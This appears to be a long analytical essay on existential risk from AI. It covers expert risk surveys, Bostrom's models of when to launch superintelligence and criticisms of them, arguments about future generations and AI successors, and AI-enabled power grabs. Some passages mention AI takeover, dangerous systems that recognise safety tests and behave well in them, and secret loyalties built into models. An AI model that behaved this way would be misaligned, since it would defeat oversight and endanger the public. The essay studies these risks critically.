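Nobody can measure the chance of an event like this, and expert estimates vary greatly with the group surveyed and the question asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 about the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Such a catastrophe would still be far short of extinction. The median expert gave it a 2 per cent chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and a 10 per cent chance if progress is so fast that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best people at both intellectual and physical work.

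AI safety specialists give higher figures. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* surveyed 59 people who attended a conference on existential risk in 2026. In February, their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, was 25 per cent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. Many of them presumably chose this work because they already thought the risk was high. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how strong such selection can be. People who came to a Harvard event on the subject put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI at around 50 per cent before it began.

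Losing control would not necessarily mean that everyone dies. In the online discussion of the conference survey, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 per cent. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive on average and have about a one in four chance of causing human extinction. Together, these figures imply a roughly 9 per cent chance that AI takes over within ten years and humans go extinct as a result, although the deaths could come much later.

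Some well-known individuals have also estimated the risk. Amodei has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Häggström puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages, far more than he considers acceptable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reports that Yudkowsky's estimate is above 95 per cent.

Most AI researchers worry more about other things than existential risk. Karanam's 2025 article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 of them what worried them most about AI. Only about 3 per cent named existential risk, while 9 per cent named misinformation and 7 per cent jobs. This is compatible with the other estimates, because someone can believe there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction and still worry more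 about harms that are already happening.

Surveys from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. In the best known, from 2023, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk 2026) gives the median of the 1,321 answers as 5 per cent and the mean as 16.2 per cent. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubted that most people who answer such surveys analyse the risk carefully. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another early attempt to estimate the risk, which brought together 22 people who disagreed about it. The worried group put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per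 cent.

Kauk also asked 241 language models the 2023 question, and their median answer was 10 per cent. He thinks they were probably repeating what people had written, so their agreement adds little evidence. The human estimates make it hard to dismiss the danger as a fringe concern or to treat extinction as certain, but they do not establish a precise risk.

### Whether general intelligence is itself a liability

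Most of this debate assumes that an aligned superintelligence would be safe, but Klotz argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) that general intelligence is dangerous even when aligned. Horseshoe crabs have existed without it for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. In mass extinctions, small bodies and varied diets seem to have helped animals survive, but there is no sign that large brains did. Humans have acquired several ways to destroy themselves, mostly within the past century. Klotz thinks this is no accident, because the knowledge that lets people cure diseases and generate nuclear power also lets them make pathogens and bombs. An aligned AGI could produce such knowledge much faster.

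The evolutionary comparison is weak. It compares horseshoe crabs, a group of related species, with *Homo sapiens*, a single species, and Klotz acknowledges that looking at surviving groups leaves out all the simple creatures that died out. Cyanobacteria, one of his examples of a durable form of life, may also contradict his claim that no other survival strategy endangers the species that uses it. They filled the air with oxygen, and many geologists think this helped cause an ice age severe enough to threaten the bacteria themselves.

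Intelligence can also prevent extinction, for example by deflecting an asteroid. Klotz calls this the most compelling objection to his view. He replies that people have so far created new dangers faster than they have learned to control them, an argument that does not depend on the example of horseshoe crabs. An AI that faithfully served its users would help a terrorist as readily as a doctor, unless its makers also taught it whom to refuse.

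## How much risk of death the benefits could justify

Experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe range from a few per cent to more than 95. Whether a given risk is too high depends on what people would gain by taking it and what would happen to them otherwise. Bostrom weighs these in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), counting only people alive today, as Ruth does. He asks when launching superintelligence would give them the longest and best lives, and finds that on this view even a large risk of extinction can be worth taking.

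### Surgery or Russian roulette

Yampolskiy and others have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day without superintelligence. He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease, who can expect to live only a few more months without a bypass operation. The operation might kill him, but if it succeeds he gains many years in better health. Whether to operate, and when, depends on how much risk he will tolerate, how much better his life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available. Unlike building superintelligence, the operation risks only the life of the patient, who consents to it.

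The simplest version of the choice is between launching now and never launching. Write m0 for the mortality hazard today, meaning the chance per year that a living person dies, and m1 for the hazard after a successful launch. If a hazard stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by it. Write q0 and q1 for the quality of life before and after. Without superintelligence, people can expect q0/m0 years, adjusted for quality. With a launch that carries a risk x of killing everyone at once, they can expect (1 − x)·q1/m1. Launching is better if

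x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0)

Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). He assumes that after a successful launch of superintelligence, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent a year. This gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If life gets longer but no better, the highest acceptable risk of death is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent. If life expectancy rises only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

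The higher figure requires medicine to stop ageing, while cures for particular diseases would give a figure closer to the lower one. Both assume that everyone gets the treatment. If only one person in ten got it, average life expectancy after a launch would be 176 years and the formula would still allow a risk of 77 per cent, but nine people in ten would be taking that risk without any gain in life expectancy.

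### How long to wait for safer systems

A launch can also come later, after more safety research. Suppose the risk p falls at a constant relative rate k, so that after t years it is p0·e^(−kt), where p0 is the risk today. For someone who is still alive, waiting a little longer has three effects:

- The risk at launch falls by k·p per year of waiting, which is worth k·p/m1 years of life.
- The person may die before the launch, at a rate of m0 per year, and so lose the (1 − p)/m1 years that a launch would bring on average.
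- The person lives through the wait itself, which adds one year per year.

Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

k·p/m1 + 1 > m0·(1 − p)/m1

Multiplying by m1 and collecting the terms in p gives p > (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k). People should launch once the risk has fallen to the value on the right. Bostrom gets the same result in an appendix by finding the launch date that maximises expected remaining years. In the present notation, his formula for the wait is

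t = (1/k)·ln[p0·(m0 + k)/(m0 − m1)]

and the wait is zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. If safety research makes no progress at all, k is zero and the threshold is 97 per cent again.

Take a starting risk of 50 per cent. If k is 1 per cent a year, the threshold is 69 per cent, so people should launch at once. If k is 10 per cent, they should wait about 9.5 years, until the risk is down to 19 per cent. If k is 100 per cent, they should wait only about three years, until it is 2.4 per cent. (A continuous rate of 100 per cent cuts the risk by 63 per cent in a year, because it applies to an ever smaller remainder.)

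The wait is longest at the middle rate because slow progress does not justify waiting, while fast progress soon lowers the risk enough to launch. At 1 per cent, the first year of waiting would lower the risk by only half a percentage point. A person would also have a 2.5 per cent chance of dying that year, before a launch with an even chance of success, which would reduce their chance of benefiting by 1.25 points. At 10 per cent, the same year would lower the risk by about five points. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, waiting becomes worthwhile once the rate exceeds about 2.4 per cent, and the wait is longest, at 9.6 years, when the rate is about 8 per cent.

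Bostrom's constant hazard overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A hazard of 2.5 per cent a year would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, but about 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. The average person has 40 years left, but most deaths are decades away, so far fewer than one person in forty will die in the first year. With a hazard of 0.75 per cent and k at 10 per cent, people should wait about 20 years, until the risk is down to 6 per cent. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older, so the right delay is between 9.5 and 20 years.

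The wait also depends on life expectancy after a launch. If that were only 60 years, Bostrom's own hazard would give a wait of 20 years. Increasing it beyond 1,400 years makes little difference, since even an infinite lifespan would raise the threshold only from 19 to 20 per cent.

### Impatience, caution and who is worst off

Bostrom then adds complications, and the table shows the effects of three of them. The waiting times are his, and the thresholds follow from his formulas.

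| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Wait from 50% risk that falls by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 97% | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 44% | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years |
| The same, and each added year is worth less than the one before | 61% | 8.4 years |

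Discounting makes the largest difference. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts for about 33 years and one of 40 years for about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice the shorter one. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, discounting changes the advice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. Discounting can also favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be far better than life today, because people who discount the future want the better life sooner.

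The last row of the table reflects that ten more years mean more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. Bostrom takes the strength of this effect from studies in health economics. This effect makes people slightly more cautious.

With safety tests, the launch date can depend on the results instead of being fixed in advance. In Bostrom's model, nobody knows the true risk when the system is ready, but it is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. A single pass would lower the average estimate from 50 per cent to about 20, and a single failure would raise it to about 80. People should launch early after a series of passes and wait after failures. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a risk of 10 per cent from one of 20. They are also useless if whoever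 decides ignores the results, as Bostrom notes, or if a dangerous system can recognise a test and behave well in it.

People have conflicting interests in the launch date. With k at 10 per cent and a starting risk of 50 per cent, the timing formula gives a wait of less than a month for someone with ten years to live, but about 13 years for someone with sixty. The poor and the sick also have less to lose. Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worst off would bring the launch forward. He considers an exception, the view that about seventy years make a full life and that living longer adds little. On that view, the young have the most to lose and the launch should come much later. He replies that old age seems dispensable mainly because it now brings illness and loneliness, and that old people value it even so. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would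 give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

### Why Bostrom would hurry and then pause

These models assume that safety improves at a steady rate, but Bostrom thinks it more likely that progress would be fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. After that, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for the next five years, and 2 per cent from then on. If the risk is 50 per cent today, it will be 39 per cent when AGI arrives. The best pause at that point is 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to about 20 per cent.

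If people could also bring AGI forward, the best option by Bostrom's calculation would be to build it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years. AGI would then launch five years sooner, with a risk of about 26 per cent. Bostrom therefore advises developing AGI quickly, then being ready to pause briefly before using it widely, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Two further considerations favour a short pause over a long one. Systems close to AGI might make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, and a longer pause would prolong that danger. Pauses can also go wrong. Work might move to military projects or less careful countries, computing power might pile up and make later progress more abrupt, or a temporary halt might become permanent. Bostrom therefore finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use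 up its lead on safety work, since such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he also says any lead is now a matter of months, which is shorter than many of the pauses he recommends.

A medical breakthrough would change his advice. If people could expect age-related decline to drop by 90 per cent within five years without AGI, he thinks it might make sense to put off the launch for about 50 years, because most people would still live to see the launch. Aguirre's narrower tools could therefore provide some of the benefits of superintelligence and, by slowing ageing, reduce the number of people who would die waiting for the rest.

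### When the benefit is mainly wealth

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk economic growth would justify. He models a planner who wants to maximize total welfare and must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but brings a constant chance of extinction every year. The answer depends heavily on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

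An example of the same form shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year with a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and that turning it off ends the risk but keeps the gains. Another year is worth it if people value a tenth of their consumption more than a hundredth of their lives, so they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in it. Suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today. If every doubling of consumption adds equally to welfare, they should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a risk of about 4 per cent.

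Economists disagree about which of these assumptions is closer to the truth, so even people who agree on every forecast about AI could differ by a factor of eight on how much risk growth justifies. Richer people have more reason to be careful, because another car adds little to their lives but they would still lose everything by dying. When Jones also assumes that AI lowers mortality, the tolerable risk is much higher, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra goods do. Bostrom's high thresholds also depend much more on very long lives than on wealth.

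Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the risk of launching AGI with the other dangers to humanity that build up during a delay. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to accept. He also worried that people who care mainly about their own survival would rationally accept a higher risk, so safer methods might just lead them to launch earlier.

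### How small risks add up

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says his own might be as high as 2 per cent.

By coincidence, Aaronson has also put the chance that superintelligent AI destroys humanity at 2 per cent. In *On being wrong about AI*, he jokes at his own expense that this is the geometric mean of the 50 per cent that his most worried friends might consider sane and the 0.1 per cent that his other friends might. This figure is a forecast, whereas the Faust parameter is the highest risk a person would accept. Someone who shared his forecast but would accept only a 0.1 per cent risk should oppose the launch.

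A 2 per cent limit on the risk from each launch allows a much higher total risk if there are many launches. The chance of surviving n separate risks of 2 per cent is 0.98^n. It first falls below half after 35 launches, when it is 49.3 per cent. Five developers who each launched one such system a year would reach 35 launches in seven years. To keep the total risk from those 35 launches at 2 per cent, each would have to carry a risk of less than 0.06 per cent, or about 1 in 1,700.

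This calculation applies only if the risks are independent. They might instead all depend on one unknown fact, such as whether a particular training method produces systems that obey people. In that case, if the first system is safe, so are the other 34, and the total risk stays at about 2 per cent. Real launches would probably fall between these two cases, because developers share methods but keep building more capable systems, which may fail in new ways.

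Bostrom assumes a single launch, after which AI poses no further danger. If a successful launch still left a 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction, life expectancy afterwards would be about 93 years rather than 1,400, and the highest acceptable risk at launch would drop from 97 to 57 per cent. His result therefore holds only if the superintelligence stays safe for centuries and keeps other dangerous systems in check.

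### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Häggström attacks Bostrom's paper in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). He doubts that people want to maximise their life expectancy. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would not answer 95 per cent or even 1 per cent. Bostrom's own way of modelling caution, which is to give extra years diminishing returns, supports this doubt. Without discounting, it implies that someone with 40 years left should be willing to toss a coin between dying today and living another 103 years, which few people would do.

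In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit, another critic, adds that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agrees that people have such wishes, but answers that love for one's children is a reason to wait and love for one's parents is a reason to hurry, so the two may roughly cancel out. He also says that AI could explain the world better than anyone does now. He set aside the wish for the world not to end, which he says belongs in a separate analysis. He defends examining the implications of one moral view at a time, without claiming that the view is correct.

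The reply about parents and children overlooks that a mother might accept a 20 per cent risk to her own life but refuse a 20 per cent chance that she, her children and everyone they know die on the same day. Bostrom's formulas treat the two alike, because they add up expected years one person at a time. Even a modest concern for others changes the result. One commenter calculated that with a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, purely selfish people should wait eight months. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of those who come later, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would be 6 per cent instead of 19.

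Many readers found it monstrous to treat a 97 per cent risk as acceptable. The same commenter pointed out that the formula would equally justify killing 97 per cent of people for certain to give the rest 1,400 years each. Bostrom replies that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97 per cent, not that such a risk is acceptable. He says the model leaves out diminishing returns and fairness between people, and that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology advance. This answers the charge about 97 per cent better than it answers the commenter's follow-up, that the more careful models also justify large risks. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 5 per cent a year, the basic timing model gives a launch at 32 per cent, and Bostrom's preferred strategy of hurrying and pausing involves a 26 per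 cent risk in the scenario above.

The most important objection for policy is that nobody knows how fast safety research lowers the risk. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, the timing formula gives no wait if that rate, k, is 2 per cent and almost nine years if it is 5, and no one can measure k precisely enough to know which is closer to the truth. The short pauses are even more sensitive to Bostrom's assumptions. In his main set of scenarios, 32 of the 44 recommended pauses end exactly when one of his assumed periods of faster progress ends. He advises readers not to dwell on the numbers, which he intends to illustrate general patterns. Some patterns hold when the numbers change, such as that very slow progress is a poor reason to wait. But the advice to hurry towards AGI depends on a period of rapid safety progress once AGI arrives, and the evidence that the most capable models are becoming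 harder to oversee is a reason to doubt that this will happen.

Kulveit and Häggström also expect people to read Bostrom's paper as policy advice. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, since nobody controls the timing and a badly implemented pause could do harm. Häggström calls Bostrom's decision to consider only existing people a "deniability clause" and says the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares. Bostrom concedes that people may well quote him loosely, but says he has no particular talent for staying on message. Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

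The critics have a point about the wording. In his conclusion, Bostrom calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without adding that the analogy holds only if people now alive are all that matters. When the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract in February 2026, its readers saw the surgery comparison and the slogan, but not the disclaimer about policy, which comes much later in the paper. A developer could easily take the first half of the slogan as a reason to hurry, then skip the pause if a rival were only a few months behind.

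## Future generations and AI successors

Bostrom's advice to hurry depends on counting only people alive today. More than twenty years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), he counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that safety matters far more than speed.

### Why safety comes before speed

The paper first estimates how many lives are lost through delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom cites an estimate that an advanced civilisation could use the resources of one star to run 10⁴² computer operations a second, and he assumes a human brain needs about 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, 10³⁸ lives are lost for every century of delay, or about 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a computer can have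 a mind, he gives a lower figure based on ten billion biological humans around each star. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people, and delay would lose more than 10¹³ lives a second.

Delay would lose some of the future lives that the stars could support, but extinction would lose far more. Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use the stars for just one billion, a year's delay would lose a billionth of the total, while extinction would lose all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of up to 10 million years, which is 1 per cent of a billion. The number of lives per star cancels out, so the result is the same whether the minds are digital or biological.

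Bostrom concludes that utilitarians, who want as much total welfare as possible, should make reducing existential risk their first priority. He says the same follows for anyone who adds up welfare across people and does not discount later lives. He also noted in 2003 that those who care only about existing people have a reason to hurry, and his 2026 calculation builds on that idea.

The timing model for existing people can show how much the answer changes. On the impersonal view, waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in risk exceeds the share of the future lost to a year's delay. The table gives the best wait and the risk at launch, assuming a starting risk of 50 per cent.

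| Who counts, and what else could go wrong | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people only | 9.5 years (19%) | No wait (50%) |
| Everyone, with a billion years at stake | 177 years (1 in 100 million) | About 1,540 years (1 in 10 million) |
| Everyone, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes until launch | 39 years (1%) | 170 years (9%) |

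The last row matters because humanity could die out from another cause while waiting for safer AI. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows that for people who care about their descendants, a constant risk of extinction works like a discount rate on the whole future, because extinction, unlike a parent's death, leaves no descendants alive. The table assumes that a successful superintelligence would end the other dangers. On that assumption, Daniel, who would wait fifty years to cut the risk from AI from 10 per cent to 1, should build now if nuclear war, engineered diseases and all other dangers carry a combined extinction risk of more than about 0.19 per cent a year.

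### Objections to counting possible people

Bostrom claims that even the slightest effect on the chance of reaching the stars matters more than any effect on when it happens. This argument multiplies tiny probabilities by enormous values, and decision theorists have long disagreed about whether that is legitimate. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, or 10 billion if the 10¹⁶ people who might one day live on Earth also count. With Bostrom's largest estimates, even a risk of 10⁻³⁰ amounts to trillions of expected deaths. Häggström suspects that his chance of setting off a global catastrophe is higher than 10⁻³⁰ whenever he crosses a street, so anyone who took these calculations literally could hardly justify leaving the house.

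That is a good reason to distrust the claim about the slightest effect, but it is a weak objection to worrying about a 10 per cent risk, which is not tiny. The case for waiting also doesn't depend on astronomical numbers of future people. In Daniel's example, a fifty-year delay means that about four in ten living people miss the cure for ageing, but it raises humanity's chance of survival by nine percentage points. If a future life counts for as much as a cure does for someone now alive, he should wait, provided he expects at least five future people for each living one. That is about 40 billion people, or three centuries of births at today's rate.

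A deeper objection is that possible people have no claim to exist. A couple who decide not to have a child do not wrong that child, because the child never exists. On this view, extinction is terrible for the people who die, but the absence of later generations is no further loss.

Almost any large decision affects who will be born because, as Bostrom notes, it changes which sperm fertilise which eggs. Suppose a government buries toxic waste that will make people ill in 300 years. Under a different policy, those people would never have been born. If their lives are still worth living, the government has made none of them worse off, yet most people would think it had done something wrong. One response is to give future people some weight, but less than people alive now. Even if each counted for a hundredth as much, Daniel's thousand future people for each living person would be enough to make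 him wait.

Häggström has some sympathy for arguments that appeal to future lives but now considers them "an impractical detour". He thinks people do not need to hear about their successors a million years from now to object to an AI that might kill them and their families by 2030. He is probably right about how to persuade the public, but his point does not answer someone who accepts Bostrom's later reasoning and would take that risk for the chance of a much longer life. The interests of later generations give such a person a reason to wait even though their own prospects do not.

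### Surviving and flourishing

In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that humanity could survive and still lose most of what it might have had, whereas *Astronomical Waste* treats the future as either a success or a failure. MacAskill distinguishes surviving, or avoiding catastrophes such as extinction and permanent disempowerment, from flourishing, or how good the future is if humanity survives.

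In his example, which uses figures close to his own views, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and if it survives, the future will be 10 per cent as good as the best that people could feasibly achieve. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add a 20 per cent chance of a future worth 10 per cent, a gain of 2 per cent. Leaving the risk unchanged and making the surviving future as good as possible would add 90 points in the 80 per cent of cases where humanity survives, a gain of 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. Improving the future from 10 per cent of its potential to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all the risk.

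Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, offers reasons why the figure might be as low as 10 per cent. It describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in peace and freedom, with nature restored and very little suffering among animals or machines. It then lists ways a rich and free society might still go badly wrong without noticing, as slave-owning societies often did. People might own vast numbers of digital minds and treat them as mere software. Or they might give those minds the vote and soon be outvoted, which would be a disaster if human values matter in particular. They might fill the galaxy with machines that feel bliss but have no friendships or knowledge, which would be close to ideal on one theory of welfare and nearly worthless on another. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest multiplying such factors instead of averaging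 them, so a society that got six of them 70 per cent right would achieve only 12 per cent of its potential.

The low figure also depends on how MacAskill and Moorhouse measure value. On their measure, a future is a tenth as good as the best one if people should be indifferent between having it for certain and taking a one in ten chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise. They accept that a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would therefore be better than a guarantee of many futures that seem wonderful, though they admit that this is not intuitively obvious. Someone who would refuse to stake the hundred billion happy people on such a gamble should rate common-sense utopia much higher. If it is 90 per cent as good as the best future, and humanity would reach it by surviving, then removing the risk of catastrophe gains 18 per cent of the best future's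 value, while perfecting the future gains only 8 per cent.

MacAskill's main doubt is whether anyone can do much about flourishing, so he claims only that it deserves roughly as much priority as survival. Still, his distinction between the two adds a reason to avoid a very fast intelligence explosion, even a safe one. Explosive growth could let people start settling other star systems within years or decades, and the first settlers might claim nearly all the resources humanity will ever be able to reach. MacAskill would rather humanity first reach a state he calls "viatopia", in which existential risk is very low, many possible futures remain open and people make the big decisions after careful reflection.

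### The case for AI successors

If computers can have minds, nearly all of Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives would be digital. Some people infer that humanity need not survive for the future to go well. Their argument has three premises, though not every advocate relies on all of them:

1. What makes the future good is minds and their welfare, whatever species they belong to.
2. AI could have far more of both than humans.
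3. It is natural for one form of life to give way to another, and people have no good reason to resist it.

The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" in the 1980s. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from trial and error, calls AI the inevitable next step in the development of the universe. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he says people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

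Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises symposia on what he calls a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Samuel, 2026) reports that employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended his New York symposium in September 2025. At the symposium, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asked why anyone should insist on this torch if another could carry the flame further.

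Google's co-founder Larry Page made a similar point in 2015 when he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for opposing a takeover by digital minds. Musk may have moved closer to Page since. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts up a larger one). Many readers took him to mean that AI should replace humanity, according to Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*

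### Whether succession is natural

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave four reasons for thinking AI succession is inevitable: humanity has no unified government or shared outlook, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He describes AI as the latest stage in the universe's development, from dust to stars, then to planets with life, and now to designed beings. He says people can choose whether to see these beings as their offspring or be horrified by them.

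Patel accepted all four steps but pointed out that they leave open what kind of succession it will be. Future Nazis would be human too, but nobody would be content to hand them power for that reason. Sutton remarked that the present world is bad enough to make him open to change. Patel replied that a Russian who was tired of the tsar in the 1900s should still have asked what kind of change was on offer. Patel is right that inevitability would not make succession good. Death from smallpox was natural, and for most of history nobody could prevent it, but people were right to eradicate the disease when they could.

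### Successors that feel nothing

AI successors might prove theorems, build cities and talk about their feelings, yet have no experiences at all. If so, by the advocates' own standard, a galaxy full of them would be worth no more than a galaxy of rocks, and humanity would have died for nothing. Nobody yet knows how to rule this out. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, which existing AI systems lack and may never need. He would also want successors to be distinct individuals and to have some interest in art and philosophy. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would study physics because it helps with that goal, but might have no use for music.

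Uncertainty about consciousness does not automatically favour caution. If AI successors could have a thousand times as much welfare as humanity but had only a 1 per cent chance of being conscious, their expected welfare would still be ten times humanity's. Someone who simply maximises expected welfare would then accept a 99 per cent chance of a universe without consciousness. Hendrycks (2026) warns in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a cosmos of blissful AIs, and this reasoning could lead them to do so.

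Even they should wait. If a billion years are at stake, a century of research into machine consciousness would use up one ten-millionth of that time, while a mistake could lose all of it. Humanity could also stay alive both during the research and after it. Leaving the Sun to people would deprive the successors of one star in 10¹³. A strict maximiser would still want that star, because by Bostrom's figures it could support 10²⁵ digital minds, but few people would think this a good enough reason to kill eight billion humans.

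### Conscious successors that killed us

Suppose AI successors were certainly conscious and much happier than people, but killed everyone to take over. Most people would call this mass murder, though it may be a good outcome if total welfare is all that matters. If a family killed its neighbours and raised happier children in their house, the children's happiness would not excuse the killing. People have a right not to be killed, even if others would make better use of the space. New generations normally replace old ones without violating this right, because they do not kill their parents to take their place.

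Sutton seems to agree at least in part, since he told Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. But he also argues that succession will happen because nobody is in a position to stop it, which would leave those who object with no choice. Faggella's definition has a similar gap, since it does not specify who must prefer the successor. Consent seems unlikely at present. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a poll of just over 2,000 Americans, who did not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia attractive.

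Some people might choose to become digital, for example by uploading their minds to computers. This would violate nobody's rights, although an upload might be a copy that feels nothing. Forcing it on others would be much like the killing in the example. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the debate about AI successors overlooks a larger group who want transformed versions of humans to replace the biological species. Critics also suspect AI companies of favouring a handover, in which people survive but an AI takes control. Amodei rejected this in late 2026, but Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, doubts that he meant it.

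Page's charge of speciesism still needs an answer, because species seems a poor measure of how much someone's suffering matters. But people can prefer a future for their own descendants without thinking that other minds count for less, just as parents can put their children first without thinking them more valuable than other children. *Why I am not a successionist* defends this preference even if AI successors would produce more total welfare. The preference would not justify cruelty to conscious machines. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton says that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be wrong, and he has a point. If these systems can suffer, that is also a reason to hesitate before creating them.

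In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that people should preserve it. But if a threat such as an incurable virus brings extinction close, they think a successor able to hand on some of that value may be worth considering. Creating successors would not cause anyone's death in that case, because humanity would be dying out anyway.

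## Power, dependence and purpose in a world with safe superintelligence

Even if developers solve alignment, so that superintelligence does what its operators intend and kills nobody, people might still regret building it. A small group could use it to rule everyone else. Even if nobody seized power, governments and companies could stop serving people they no longer need. And people who were free, safe and rich might find that nothing they did made any difference. These objections need separate answers. For example, good laws might prevent a coup but not help a surgeon whose patients no longer need her.

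### Rulers who need nobody's help

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and declared a state of emergency, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal is an unreliable check on power, though. In Beijing in 1989, a general refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square, but other commanders obeyed and the army killed at least several hundred people.

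In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that AI could remove the check altogether. Swarms of armed drones could follow every citizen, and a powerful AI could read all electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government. He worries most about too few "fingers on the button", which could let a handful of people command an army without anyone else's cooperation.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally rather than to the law. A developer could build a secret loyalty into a model and sell it to the armed forces. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at hacking, weapons design and strategy.

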